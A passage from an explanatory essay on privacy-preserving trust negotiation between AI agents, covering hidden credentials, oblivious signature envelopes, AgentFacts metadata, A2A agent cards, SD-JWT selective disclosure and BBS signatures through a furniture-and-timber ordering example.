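2. The sales agent replies with its policy, which is a bank letter for at least $1 million.
3. The purchasing agent may show the letter only to companies with an audited data-protection certificate, so it asks for one.
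4. The sales agent may show its certificate only to registered trade buyers, so it asks for a registration.
5. The registration is not sensitive, and the purchasing agent sends it.
6. The sales agent sends the certificate, the purchasing agent sends the letter, and the supplier grants credit.

Winsborough and colleagues call this strategy parsimonious because each side sends only what the other has asked for. In their eager strategy, each side sends every credential as soon as the other has met the conditions for its release. Eager negotiation is simpler, but the purchasing agent might hand over an insurance certificate that nobody needed. In parsimonious negotiation, the requests reveal information. The counter-request in step 3 suggests that the buyer has a bank letter worth protecting, and step 2 reveals the supplier's credit threshold to any caller.

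The procedure also fails in cases where it should succeed, and *Privacy enhanced automated trust negotiation* lists three causes. First, a credential must be disclosed whole or not at all, so if a supplier may see the credit line on a letter but not the missed payments, it sees neither. Second, classic negotiation requires exact values where a range would do. Revealing single fields addresses the first problem, and proving predicates addresses the second. The third cause is a cycle of policies, which needs a different kind of cryptography.

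### When neither side can go first

Suppose a foreign ministry clears certain companies to furnish its embassies. The clearance scheme is public, but the list of companies is secret, because a spy who wanted to hide a microphone in an ambassador's desk would start with the company that makes it. The ministry therefore allows a cleared company to show its certificate only to other cleared companies. A furniture maker and a timber supplier, both cleared, want to discuss an embassy order.

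The purchasing agent is not allowed to show its certificate until it has seen the sales agent's, and vice versa, so the negotiation fails even though both are willing to talk. *Oblivious Signature-Based Envelope*, by Li, Du and Boneh, opens with the same situation, in which Alice and Bob each have top-secret clearance and are allowed to reveal it only to others who have it.

The only secret in the furniture maker's certificate is that the ministry signed it, since anyone could type the text "this company has embassy clearance" above a company's name and public key. So the furniture maker can send the text without the signature, and the supplier can reply with an encrypted message, called the envelope, which the furniture maker can open only if it has the ministry's signature on that text. The supplier does not find out whether the envelope opened.

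The scheme for RSA signatures takes one message in each direction. If the ministry uses the toy RSA key from earlier, with public key (33, 3) and private key 7, and the text has digest 2, the ministry's signature is 2⁷ mod 33 = 29.

1. The buyer picks a random number, 2, and sends 29 × 2² mod 33 = 17.
2. The supplier cubes 17, which gives 29, and divides by the digest, which gives 31 (because 2 × 31 leaves 29 modulo 33). It picks its own random number, 4, and computes 31⁴ mod 33 = 16. This is the key that locks the envelope.
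3. The supplier sends the locked envelope along with the number 2³ˣ⁴ mod 33 = 4.
4. The buyer raises 4 to its own random number and gets 4² = 16, the same key.

A buyer without clearance sends a random power of 2 in the first step. Because 2⁹ mod 33 is also 17, the supplier cannot tell the two kinds of buyer apart. But the buyer without clearance cannot compute the key without finding the cube root of 4 modulo 33. This is easy with such a small modulus, but with one of realistic size it is as hard as forging the ministry's signature.

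With one envelope, the supplier could send its whole certificate inside, but it would have no guarantee of receiving the buyer's in return. Li and colleagues reduce this imbalance with a second envelope. Both sides first send the unsigned texts of their certificates. The supplier then puts a random number r₁ in an envelope that only a cleared buyer can open. The buyer puts r₁ and its own random number r₂ in an envelope that only a cleared supplier can open, replacing r₁ with 0 if it could not open the first envelope. The supplier sends back r₂ if it finds r₁ inside, and otherwise stops.

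| Supplier cleared? | Buyer cleared? | Supplier learns | Buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The buyer is cleared | The supplier is cleared |
| Yes | No | The buyer is not cleared | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing | The supplier is not cleared, or gave up |
| No | No | Nothing | Nothing |

A company learns something about the other only if it has clearance itself, as the ministry wanted. The exchange also protects against resale, because both sides end up convinced without seeing each other's signatures or being able to prove anything to a third party. The protection depends on companies without clearance sending the same messages as everyone else. If only embassy suppliers ran the protocol, running it would identify them.

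### Keeping the verifier's policy secret

Holt and colleagues independently arrived at a similar idea, called hidden credentials. They used identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. The supplier encrypts its first message to the text "furniture maker, embassy clearance", and the ministry's signature on this text is the decryption key. The buyer tries its credentials on the message to see whether one decrypts it. It never has to show a credential, send the credential's text, or know the supplier's policy in advance.

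A verifier has several reasons to keep its policy secret. Frikken, Atallah and Li (2004) note in *Hidden Access Control Policies with Hidden Credentials* that if the policy were known, forgers would learn which credentials to forge and honest users would adjust their behaviour to the rule. A furniture maker that knew about the $1 million threshold could arrange a larger credit line for a week and cancel it after delivery. The policy may also be a trade secret, for example if the supplier has found an unusual way to predict which small workshops pay on time.

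The original hidden credentials protected policies only in part, because a recipient could see how the policy was structured and which of its attributes had opened the message. *Concealing Complex Policies with Hidden Credentials* (Bradshaw, Holt and Seamons, 2004) split the decryption secret to better conceal complex policies from recipients who did not satisfy them. Frikken and colleagues went further by having the two sides evaluate the policy jointly on scrambled data, so that the requester learns only whether she got the resource and its owner does not learn even that. For arbitrary policies, the communication grows as 2ⁿ with the number of attributes n, so a policy with 20 attributes needs on the order of a million units. A version that needs less communication handles only some kinds of policy.

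Two years later, Frikken, Li and Atallah combined hidden policies with access rules for each credential in *Trust Negotiation with Hidden Credentials, Hidden Policies, and Policy Cycles* (2006), and reversed the eager strategy. Eager negotiation starts with the credentials that have no conditions and adds those that the other side has unlocked, so in the embassy case it never adds either certificate. The reverse strategy starts by treating every credential as usable and strikes out those whose conditions fail. If both companies have clearance, each certificate satisfies the condition on the other, and both remain usable. If the supplier has no clearance, the buyer's certificate is struck out in the first round. The two sides have to do this on encrypted values, since otherwise each would see which of the other's credentials remained usable.

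But the oak supplier has to know the outcome. Frikken and colleagues point out that hiding the result works for messages, which a recipient either can or cannot decrypt, but often fails for services, which somebody has to deliver and account for. A supplier that ships on credit knows that the buyer passed. If its policy is also secret, it can write one whose only condition is the fact it wants to learn, such as embassy clearance or a credit line above $2 million. Access rules for each credential limit this probing, because the buyer can refuse to let the bank letter count unless the supplier has the right certificate, but they do not stop a supplier that has that certificate.

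### Goals that conflict

Keeping the policy secret therefore conflicts with minimal disclosure, because a buyer cannot refuse an excessive question that it cannot see. Several other pairs of goals also conflict.

| Goals | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|
| Unlinkability and revocation | The simplest revocation list contains serial numbers, and an agent that shows its serial number each time is easy to recognise |
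| Policy secrecy and revocation | Hidden credentials need text that the sender can guess, and nobody can guess a serial number or an exact expiry date |
| Freshness and secrecy towards the issuer | If the agent fetches a new bank letter for every deal, the bank can count the deals |
| Non-transferability and evidence | A proof that the supplier cannot resell is also one that it cannot show to a court or a credit insurer |
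| Unlinkability and limits on total use | Verifiers that cannot recognise a buyer cannot add up its orders |

The second conflict is serious enough that Li and colleagues doubt hidden credentials can work at all with public-key certificates, which must by standard include serial numbers and validity periods. With their own envelopes, the buyer sends the certificate's text first, including the serial number, so the supplier doesn't have to guess it. But the supplier can then use the serial number to recognise the buyer next time.

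Evidence matters to the supplier because it is lending money. If the furniture maker does not pay, the supplier's insurer will ask how the supplier checked the buyer's credit, and a transcript that the supplier could have written itself is weak evidence. The parties could agree on a proof that convinces only the supplier and the insurer, but then the furniture maker has to trust the insurer not to tell others what it learns.

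The last conflict could cost the supplier the most. Suppose the purchasing agent places a $900,000 order with each of three suppliers on the same day and proves to each that its credit line is at least $1 million. All three proofs are sound, fresh and bound to their orders, yet the buyer now owes $2.7 million against a line of $2.4 million. The suppliers would notice if they could link the proofs. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya offer a partial solution, a credential that a user can show only once. The bank could issue two of these for $1 million each, and the furniture maker could use them with two suppliers who would not recognise it as the same customer. If it showed one of them twice, the verifier could demonstrate possession of all the furniture maker's pseudonyms and credentials, which is a strong deterrent. But the test works offline, so it can catch the cheat only once someone compares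 the two showings, and the supplier may have shipped the oak by then. A supplier that wants to know before it ships has to ask the bank to reserve the money, and the bank then learns about the order.

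## The case for publishing verified metadata

The furniture maker and the timber supplier can only decide what to disclose once each knows the other exists. Advocates of openness start earlier, when a buyer's agent has to find unfamiliar suppliers, compare them and judge which are safe to deal with. The buyer's agent can't do this if the suppliers' agents publish nothing, so advocates want operators to publish a standard set of facts about their agents, and independent parties to check and sign those facts.

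### Why strangers need checked facts

The simplest argument is that publishing verified metadata avoids duplicated work. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose a shared index of agents. They reason that it cuts the number of links from N × N, where every agent keeps a link to every other, to 2N. For 1,000 agents, that means 2,000 links instead of about a million. Similarly, one auditor could test the timber supplier's agent and publish the result, instead of a thousand buyers each testing it.

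A second argument comes from economics. Suppose the furniture maker wants to hire an agent to fill in customs forms for imported oak. A careful agent is worth $10 a form to it and costs the operator $7 to run, because the agent uses a large model and checks every form twice. A careless agent is worth $2 and costs $1. Half the agents on the market are of each kind, and every operator promises accurate forms on its agent's card. The furniture maker can't tell the agents apart, so it will pay at most the average value, $6. Operators of careful agents lose money at that price and leave. Buyers then realise that only careless agents remain, and they pay at most $2. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, with used cars as his example.

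A verified accuracy record would let careful agents return to the market. If an auditor certifies an agent that charges $9 a form, the agent's operator makes $2 profit per form and recovers the cost of a $1,000 audit after 500 forms.

This is a good argument for checking claims but a weaker one for publishing them. The careful operator could show its certificate only to buyers who ask, and the market would still work. It would have to publish only the facts that buyers need to work out whom to ask. Buyers also have other defences, such as sending an agent 20 forms whose correct answers they already know, although each buyer then has to repeat the work.

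Some evidence suggests that voluntary disclosure falls short. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 leading agents and finds that most of their developers share little about safety and evaluations. This does not show that careful operators are leaving the market, and the proposals for published metadata offer no evidence that they are.

### What AgentFacts contains

The most detailed proposal is a format that Grogan (2025), in *AgentFacts*, compares to the nutrition label on food. He reserves the word "fact" for a claim that an independent authority has validated. The format has about 80 fields in ten categories, which the timber supplier might fill in like this:

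| Category | What it records | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Core identity | Identifier, name, dates, overall expiry time | "Hardwood Sales Agent", valid for 24 hours |
| Baseline model | Underlying model, its provider, training data, known limits, safety tests | An open-weight model fine-tuned on timber orders |
| Classification | Type of agent, degree of autonomy, intended users | Autonomous, for businesses |
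| Capabilities | Interfaces, tools, data formats, languages, expertise | Takes orders through MCP, in English |
| Authentication and permissions | Login methods, current permissions, who granted them and until when | May write to the order system until 31 December |
| Compliance | Laws and standards that apply | GDPR, ISO 27001 |
| Performance and reputation | Speed, uptime, error rate, pricing, user ratings | 99.9% uptime, errors in 0.3% of orders |
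| Supply chain | Software components, hosting and data providers, security scans | Name of the cloud host, list of libraries |
| Verification | Signatures, signers, their confidence, revocation status | Signatures from two auditors |
| Extensibility | Room for custom fields | Timber grades |

Grogan requires only the first two categories and lets operators choose which of the others to fill in and disclose. The baseline model is therefore required, although A2A's card has no field for it. He argues that knowing the model helps a customer assess security and bias, plan for model changes, and comply with model-specific rules.

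Different authorities sign different parts. In Grogan's example, a financial firm hires an agent to draft regulatory reports. The agent's provider signs the metadata, a compliance consultancy signs for the agent's knowledge of the regulations, and a cybersecurity firm signs for its security controls. Each signature records who signed, when, which sections it covers and how confident the signer is. The financial firm sets its own policy for accepting these signatures, such as accepting only certain auditors or requiring at least two of them. If the cybersecurity firm turns out to be careless, the compliance consultancy's findings still stand.

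The confidence levels are less useful than they look because the format sets no common scale, so one auditor's 90% may mean less than another's 70%. The auditors' incentives are a bigger problem, since the operator chooses who audits its agent. Grogan expects competition to keep auditors honest because bad work would damage their reputations. Credit-rating agencies also had reputations to protect, yet before 2008 they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers paid them. A buyer that keeps its own list of acceptable auditors is better protected than one that trusts whichever signature the operator has obtained.

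Each category can have its own expiry time, because an uptime figure goes stale in minutes while a compliance certificate may last for months. When the uptime figure expires, the rest of the document remains valid. The operator can push updates to anyone who has asked for them, and each update includes a cryptographic link to the previous version.

Revocation is harder. Grogan lets verifiers rely on stored signatures when they cannot reach the issuer, so work can continue during a network failure, but verifiers can miss a revocation. Raskar and colleagues propose credentials that last less than five minutes and can be revoked within a second. A verifier benefits from the faster revocation only if it checks the issuer's revocation list. Otherwise, it may accept a revoked credential until it expires.

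### Know your agent

Know-your-customer rules require banks to identify customers before doing business with them. Grogan presents AgentFacts as the equivalent for agents, and several companies now sell or develop "know your agent" schemes. Trulioo, an identity-checking company, says the scheme it developed with PayOS verifies an agent's developer, the integrity of its code and the user's consent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF) took over another specification from the company Vouched in March 2026 and has since renamed it KYA-OS.

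These schemes check an agent's authority to act, which bank rules do not. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* distinguishes this from a customer check, which establishes that a person exists. The timber supplier needs to confirm the agent's authority before it accepts a $900,000 order.

But the banking analogy supports checking metadata more than publishing it. A bank keeps its customers' passport and income details on file, and in most countries posting them online would be illegal. The nutrition label is a better model for publication, though even a label lists only the ingredients and not the recipe.

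### The NANDA index

AgentFacts also became part of NANDA, a project that began at MIT to build open infrastructure for agents. *Beyond DNS*, which Grogan co-wrote, describes the project's index. The index holds only a tiny signed record for each agent, with its name and the addresses where others can fetch its AgentFacts document, so an operator can update an agent's facts without changing the index.

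This version of AgentFacts differs from Grogan's. Its full example, for a translation agent from Salesforce, has no field for the underlying model. It includes an auditor's performance score, but Salesforce itself issues the agent's "verified" certification, the kind of self-endorsement the format was meant to replace.

Each record can hold two addresses for the facts, one on the operator's own domain and a "private" one on a third party's server or a decentralised network. If the furniture maker's agent fetched the timber supplier's facts from the supplier's domain, the supplier could see that a large buyer was interested. If the agent uses the private address, the supplier doesn't see the request. Raskar and colleagues estimate that this adds 30 to 60 milliseconds, and they acknowledge that the timing of requests can still leak information. The private address protects only the agent that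 is asking, because anyone who uses it can read the supplier's published facts. Raskar and colleagues leave zero-knowledge proofs, which could give the supplier some secrecy, to future work.

The project has since become much less ambitious. In 2025 its authors expected trillions of agents to overwhelm the domain name system (DNS), which translates web names into network addresses. Raskar, Sharaf and Chari's *Registry-Assisted Discovery for AI Agents and Workloads Without DNS Discovery Anchors*, an Internet-Draft from July 2026, is a working document meant to inform engineers, not to become a standard. It lets companies that can publish through DNS keep doing so and reserves the index for those that can't, such as a bakery that owns a domain but has nobody to configure it. The draft's record format has no separate private address, although a third party can still host an agent's card.

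The draft also excludes reputation and search by capability. Before listing the bakery's agent, a registry needs evidence that the bakery controls the name and has authorised the card. This prevents an impostor from taking the bakery's orders, but a customer learns nothing from it about whether the agent gets orders right. In a 2026 talk, *The Agentic Web and the Bazaar Era of AI*, Raskar and Gorskikh still present AgentFacts as the signed record that makes discovery trustworthy. Operators now fill it in as a web form that produces a card for the index.

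Large companies have meanwhile built their own catalogues. Amazon's became generally available on 31 August 2026. Winks (2026) writes in *What Is AWS Agent Registry?* that companies can use it to approve and find agents, but that it does not check whether the agents are accurate. Ghumare notes that A2A still has no standard registry. Operators have several ways to list an agent, but the independent checking that would keep careful operators in the market has advanced much less.

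### A thin public card and a fuller one

A2A had reached version 1.0.1 by August 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). It offers a compromise in which an operator can publish a short card for everyone and keep an extended card for callers who log in. A caller that has fetched the extended card should use it in place of the public one for the rest of the session.

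The timber supplier might publish only its "quote a price" skill and put "take an order" in the extended card, along with each customer's hourly request limit. An anonymous attacker scanning the web would then miss the skill that writes to the order system.

Login gives less protection against a rival. If every customer gets the same extended card, a competing timber merchant only has to open an account to read all of it. The A2A Protocol specification lets the supplier serve different versions to different callers, so that the rival sees only the version it receives. But the supplier has to recognise the rival first, and the rival could register through a friendly carpentry workshop. The specification therefore advises operators to leave out anything that someone could exploit if the extended card leaked, which would include a spending limit.

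The extended card is also little help to strangers. A caller must log in to read it, so a buyer comparing suppliers for the first time often has only the public card. Logging in does not verify the contents, which are still the operator's own description.

Services use the feature very differently. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* documents an extended card identical to the public one, while Corti's *Agent cards* requires a login even for the basic card. Corti's login requirement keeps out all anonymous readers, including any new customer's agent that is looking for a service like Corti's.

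### What has to be public, and who else can read it

Advocates agree that an agent's identity, address and skills should be public, since nobody can find or contact it otherwise. The NANDA schema adds the jurisdiction whose rules apply, which helps a customer decide where to complain. Grogan adds the model. Raskar and Gorskikh also want the record to cover what an agent "is allowed to touch", though they would let the index withhold private details from callers who don't need them or lack permission.

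Whether to disclose an agent's model is the hardest of these questions to settle. Liu's experiments showed that some models obey injected instructions far more often than others, so naming the model would help buyers avoid vulnerable agents but also help attackers find them. An auditor could serve buyers fairly well by publishing the result of an injection test without naming the model, though a poor result would still attract attackers.

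Nandakumar and Jennings object that public cards let anyone list an agent's capabilities and look for ways to attack it. Raskar and colleagues recognise the danger but treat it as an open question, because the crawling that helps an attacker also makes directories and reputation systems possible. They suggest the index might restrict or slow automated reading. Slowing it would not achieve much. With a limit of 100 lookups an hour per account, one account would take 100 hours to copy an index of 10,000 agents, but 100 accounts could do it in one hour.

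A better reply is that operators can choose how visible to be. In the 2025 design, a company can list each of its agents or list only itself, in which case callers must go through the company's own registry to reach an agent. Outsiders then get poorer information, as the paper acknowledges. The 2026 draft limits exposure further by requiring each lookup to give the agent's exact identity. This prevents an attacker from requesting a list of every agent that writes to an order system, but it also prevents a furniture maker from requesting a list of every agent that sells oak. The furniture maker has to search somewhere else, and any search open to unknown buyers is also open to unknown attackers.

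Removing search from the index also does little to protect a company with a well-known web address, because A2A cards sit at a fixed path on the operator's domain. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reported in July 2026 that such cards were still rare on the open web, but that crawlers were already requesting the path.

Raskar and Gorskikh offer another defence that makes knowing an agent's metadata less useful to an attacker. In their current design, messages to a listed agent go first to a "message box" that checks the sender, enforces access rules and filters out bad requests. An attacker who has read the timber supplier's public card would still have to get a malicious order past this filter, but they give no figures on how many attacks it stops.

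## The case for revealing chosen fields of a signed card

A public agent card shows every reader the same facts, and A2A's extended card shows a second set to callers who log in. With selective disclosure, the issuer signs all the fields once in a single document, and the agent chooses which fields to show each reader. The purchasing agent can show one field to the timber supplier and another to a freight insurer, and both can check the issuer's signature without seeing the rest.

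The best argument for this approach is that it needs only hashes and ordinary signatures, which web software already handles, and doesn't need the issuer to be online when the agents meet. The verifier receives a plain statement that a person can read and an insurer can examine later. The technique also has a finished specification, SD-JWT, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets many of the internet's technical standards, published as RFC 9901 in November 2025. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed set of names and values that many websites use for logins. SD-JWT lets the issuer choose which entries can be hidden.

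### One field, from signature to check

Suppose the bank's letter contains the exact credit line and also a separate field that reads "credit line at least $1 million: yes". Under the rules that Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, laid down, the second field reaches the supplier as follows:

1. The bank draws a random salt for this field, preferably of at least 128 bits.
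2. It writes a short list, `[salt, "credit_at_least_1m", true]`, and encodes it as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. This string is the "disclosure".
3. It hashes the disclosure with SHA-256.
4. It puts the digest in a list with the digests of the other hideable fields and shuffles the list. It adds the facts that every reader may see, such as the expiry date and the agent's public key, and signs the whole letter.
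5. It gives the agent the signed letter and all the disclosures.
6. The agent sends the supplier the letter and this one disclosure.
7. The agent also signs a short statement with its own private key. The statement contains the time, the supplier's name, a nonce from the supplier, and a hash of the letter together with the chosen disclosure. This step is called key binding.
8. The supplier checks the bank's signature, hashes the disclosure and looks for the result in the signed list. It then checks the agent's signature against the public key in the letter, and ignores any digest for which it has no disclosure.

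The supplier cannot find a hidden value by hashing guesses, because a salt of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Each field needs its own salt, because revealing a field also reveals its salt. If the bank used one salt for the whole letter, an agent that revealed the yes-or-no field would let the supplier test guesses about the exact credit line.

The number of digests can reveal something even when each digest is well salted. If the bank adds a "late payments" field only for customers who have paid late, those customers' letters have one more digest than everyone else's. The bank can fix this by adding a decoy to the other letters, which is a digest of a random number that matches no field. Fett and colleagues recommend decoys whenever the presence of a field would itself reveal something.

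Decoys don't hide who signed the certificate. If the foreign ministry that clears companies to furnish embassies issued SD-JWTs only for that purpose, its name on a furniture maker's certificate would reveal the clearance before the company disclosed any field. Fett and colleagues give the example of a cancer research institute that issues only cancer registry records. To avoid this, they suggest that several issuers share one name.

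Key binding is optional, so a supplier that needs it has to require it. Otherwise a thief could strip the agent's signature from a stolen letter and present the letter as one that never had key binding. The supplier also has to check that the letter includes an expiry date, since an agent with an expired letter has a reason to hide the date. Issuers are not supposed to let agents hide such fields, but Fett and colleagues warn verifiers not to rely on that.

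Neither precaution stops the supplier from passing on what it learns. It can forward the bank's letter with the disclosure attached, and anyone who doesn't require key binding will accept it as genuine. The furniture maker therefore controls which parties its own agent shows a field to, but not who sees it afterwards.

### Answers prepared in advance

With SD-JWT, an agent can reveal a field only in full. The purchasing agent can answer the supplier's question without exposing the $2.4 million only because the bank had already put the answer in a separate field. Mobile driving licences work the same way, with separate fields for "over 18" and "over 21" alongside the date of birth.

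This method works only if the bank foresees the question. Suppose it prepares answers for $1 million and $2 million, and a supplier requires $1.2 million. A buyer with a line of $1.5 million qualifies but cannot show it, because its answers are "yes" for $1 million and "no" for $2 million. But the bank can prepare many answers, since each takes little space. An encoded digest is 43 characters long, so an answer for every $100,000 up to $10 million adds about 4,300 characters to the letter, less than two pages of text. For a predictable question about a single number, these answers do most of what a zero-knowledge proof would do. The proof becomes necessary when nobody foresaw the question, or when the answer combines figures from several issuers.

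The purchasing mandate is easier still, because the furniture maker issues it. Once the two agents have agreed on $900,000, the company can sign a mandate that authorizes its agent to place this order and omits the $950,000 limit. If the company wants to sign only once, it can prepare a series of answers, as the bank did.

Payment companies are working on similar mandates. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), designed to let merchants and banks check that a person had approved an agent's purchase. In its original message format, the suggested credential for the approval was an SD-JWT with a key-binding signature over hashes of the shopping cart and the payment details. The signature ties the approval to one purchase and lets the parties establish later which cart the buyer approved. Whether the seller can see the buyer's spending limit still depends on what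 the buyer writes into the mandate and which fields the agent reveals.

### Agent cards with hidden fields

Nandakumar and Jennings apply SD-JWT to A2A's agent cards. In their design, a registry checks an agent, writes the agent's card as an SD-JWT (an "SD-Card") and signs it. How the registry should check the agent is outside the draft's scope, so anyone relying on the signature has to trust the registry.

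Every reader sees the registry's name, the agent's identifier, name, description and software version, the dates of issue and expiry, and the agent's public key. The agent can hide its skills, extra addresses, technical capabilities, login schemes, provider, and input and output formats. How much it reveals depends on the reader's "context":

| Context | Intended reader | What the agent reveals |
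|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Name, description, names of skills |
| Internal | Other agents in the same organisation | Also addresses, capabilities and provider |
| Diagnostic | Engineers looking for a fault | Also login schemes and version details |
| Federation | Partner organisations | Whatever the partners have agreed |

The timber supplier could use this to hide the sample request for its "take an order" skill from anonymous attackers while letting its own warehouse agent read the full card. It would need to maintain only one document, and the registry's signature would cover both views. This is a clear improvement over a card that anyone can read in full.

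The contexts need more work before an operator could rely on them. The public context hides the provider, which is the company a furniture maker most wants to identify before ordering. Yet the sample card shows the agent's main web address in plain text, which would often reveal the company's name. The draft is also inconsistent, because the table above lists addresses as withheld from the public, but a sample registration request makes them public.

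A more serious problem is that the draft packs the whole skills list into one disclosure, although the public context is supposed to reveal only the names of skills. The timber supplier must either hide the list or reveal all of it, including the sample requests that an attacker wants. SD-JWT, by Fett and colleagues, already allows disclosures inside other disclosures, so the registry could make each skill's name one field and its description and examples another. Alternatively, the registry could sign a separate public card that lists only names, since Nandakumar and Jennings allow several cards per agent.

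The examples use the same salt for all seven hideable fields, which Fett and colleagues forbid, and a programmer might copy this mistake. A reader who received the skills would also know the salt for the provider field, and could hash the name and website of every known timber company until one matched. Fett and colleagues use the same salt for a surname in their example, so reusing it was probably a shortcut in drafting and not a design decision.

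The draft has two other errors that affect verification. The registry hashes each disclosure in its encoded form, as the standard requires, but under the draft, the verifier decodes it first. A verifier that did this would get a different digest and reject every genuine disclosure. The draft also makes the nonce optional, although the standard requires one. Under the draft, readers reject key-binding signatures more than five minutes old, but before then an attacker could resend a captured card to the same reader, unless the reader tracks which presentations it has already accepted.

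The draft expired at the start of September 2026, and Nandakumar and Jennings replaced it with *draft-nandakumar-agent-sd-card*. The new draft's name shows that it is also an individual proposal, since drafts that an IETF working group has adopted have names beginning with "draft-ietf". The criticisms here concern the February text. Most would be easy to address in a revision, but one is harder because it concerns the central privacy claim.

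### Who can link two presentations

If the purchasing agent shows the same SD-Card to two suppliers, they can link the two presentations, because both receive the same digests, signature and public key, any of which is enough for a match. Nandakumar and Jennings promise that the salts prevent readers from linking an agent's presentations, but salts only hide the contents of undisclosed fields.

Fett and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer a workaround called batch issuance, in which the bank signs a stack of letters with the same contents and the agent uses each one once. Every letter needs new salts and a new key pair. The bank also has to round or randomise the dates, because a letter issued at 10:42:07 is easy to recognise. A furniture maker that wants quotes from 12 suppliers would ask for 12 letters, and the suppliers could then compare the letters without finding a match.

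Under the February version of SD-Card, verifiers could still link an agent's cards if they were issued in batches. The draft requires the agent's identifier to stay the same from one card to the next, so 12 cards would share an identifier even if each had its own set of salts. Even without that requirement, the agent would need a different key for each card and a name that many other agents share to prevent linking.

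This hardly matters for the timber supplier's sales agent. The supplier wants customers to find the agent, and an agent that takes requests at a fixed address is recognisable anyway. Unlinkability mainly benefits the agent that makes the requests, which doesn't need a card under A2A. A purchasing agent could carry a card with a fresh identifier for each supplier, the name "Purchasing agent" and no address, but the rule about stable identifiers forbids this.

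Batch issuance also fails when a verifier cooperates with the issuer. Each supplier receives the bank's actual signature, so if a supplier sends the letter back and the bank has kept a record of what it signed, the bank can tell whose letter it is and where the furniture maker has been asking for quotes. Fett and colleagues conclude that no format based on salted hashes can prevent this. They advise issuers not to keep the letters they have signed, except in cases such as legal audits. Nandakumar and Jennings require registries to log every card they issue, including the agent's identity, which makes matching easier.

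A timber supplier with no reason of its own to report to the furniture maker's bank might still have to. Fett and colleagues point out that an issuer can have power over verifiers. For example, a government can order them to report, or a large service provider can make cooperation a condition of doing business on its platform. The second case seems likely for agents, because a cloud company could run the registry that signs agents' cards while also hosting many of the services that check them.

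An issuer can also learn something from an honest verifier. If the supplier asks the bank whether it has revoked a particular letter, the bank finds out who is checking. The supplier reveals less by downloading a status list that covers many letters, though the timing of the download can still give the bank a clue.

### Signatures that the agent never shows

BBS signatures solve the problem of collusion by letting the agent prove that it has the bank's signature without sending it. They are named after Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, who published the underlying scheme in 2004. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's 2001 credentials used the same principle with different mathematics.

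The calculation uses points on an elliptic curve, but ordinary numbers modulo 11 are enough to illustrate it. Suppose a letter has two fields, encoded as 3 and 1.

1. The bank combines the fields using the public constants 1, 2 and 3, which gives B = 1 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 10.
2. Its private key is x = 3. It picks a random number e = 2 and computes A = B / (x + e) = 10 / 5 = 2. The signature is the pair (A, e).
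3. To present the letter, the agent picks a random r = 4. It sends A′ = rA = 8 and B′ = rB − eA′ = 40 − 16 = 24, which is 2 modulo 11.
4. The supplier checks that B′ equals x times A′. Since 3 × 8 is also 24, it does.

In the real scheme, an operation called a pairing lets the supplier do the last step with the bank's public key, without knowing x. The agent also sends a zero-knowledge proof, similar to Schnorr's, that it derived the two numbers from a signed letter containing the field it revealed. The other fields stay hidden inside B.

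For the next supplier, the agent picks r = 6 and sends 1 and 3, which pass the same check. Any letter the bank has signed could have produced either pair with a suitable r. Even if both suppliers send everything to the bank, it can't tell from the numbers which customer they came from.

| What the agent shows | Can two suppliers link it? | Can the bank or registry link it with a supplier's help? |
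|---|---|---|
| The same SD-JWT each time | Yes | Yes |
| A new SD-JWT from a batch | No | Yes |
| An SD-Card under the February draft, even from a batch | Yes, by its identifier | Yes |
| A new proof from one BBS credential | No | No |

Every "no" in the table holds only if the revealed fields don't identify the agent. If the agent reveals its company's name, BBS protects it no better than SD-JWT does. If it reveals an unusual combination of fields, such as a 31-year-old account and a walnut specialism, the bank may be able to work out the rest.

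BBS is also less mature. In 2025 the Crypto Forum Research Group, which reviews cryptography for the IETF, was still revising its specification, and the World Wide Web Consortium's format for BBS credentials was still a candidate standard. BBS needs a special type of elliptic curve that few hardware security modules support. This is awkward for registries, because Nandakumar and Jennings want them to keep their signing keys in such modules or something equally secure. Key binding is also more complicated. Reusing the same public key would link an agent's presentations, so the agent has to prove that it holds the right key without revealing which key it is.

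In the longer term, a large quantum computer could forge both BBS signatures and the elliptic-curve signatures that SD-Card uses today. SD-JWT issuers can switch to a quantum-resistant signature without changing the rest of the format, but BBS depends on its elliptic curve throughout and would need to be replaced.

Proof size is not much of an obstacle to using BBS. In the 2025 draft, a proof takes 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden field, so a letter with 30 hidden fields needs 1,232 bytes. The 30 digests in an SD-JWT take about the same space. An operator that is mainly worried that its suppliers will compare records can use batches of SD-JWTs now. BBS is worth the extra trouble when the operator is worried about the issuer.

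### Revealing parts of a history

An agent's history is harder to share than its card, because one entry can expose a customer, a plan and a weakness at once. The IETF has begun to consider how to trace agents' actions. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which included a session on delegation and traceability. She asks why anyone needs to identify an agent, and what identifying it means for the people it acts for.

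*Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) proposes signed records with hideable fields, so that an operator can prove what happened without always proving who was involved. Each "capsule" records one action. Suppose the purchasing agent tries to order $1.2 million of leather and a company rule blocks the order. The furniture maker wants to show an insurer that its controls work, and must also answer to a regulator. It can give the regulator every field of the capsule and show the insurer only that a control blocked an action.

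| Always visible | Hideable |
|---|---|
| Action's identifier, type and time | Operator |
| Decision, such as "blocked" | Agent's identity and version |
| Kind of approver, and whether a human decided | Category of and reason for the verdict |
| Status of the action's effect | Kind of effect, and whether anyone can reverse it |
| Digests of the request and the response | Result of each rule that the agent had to satisfy |
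| Links to earlier capsules | Compliance labels |

The list of visible fields suits an auditor, who needs to know when things happened and whether a person approved them, but it also reveals a lot to a competitor. Even with the operator hidden, the capsules show how much business somebody does, as any action log does. The links between capsules probably show that they belong to the same business, so revealing the operator in one would reveal it for the rest. The visible digest of the request could also expose an order's contents if its wording is easy to guess.

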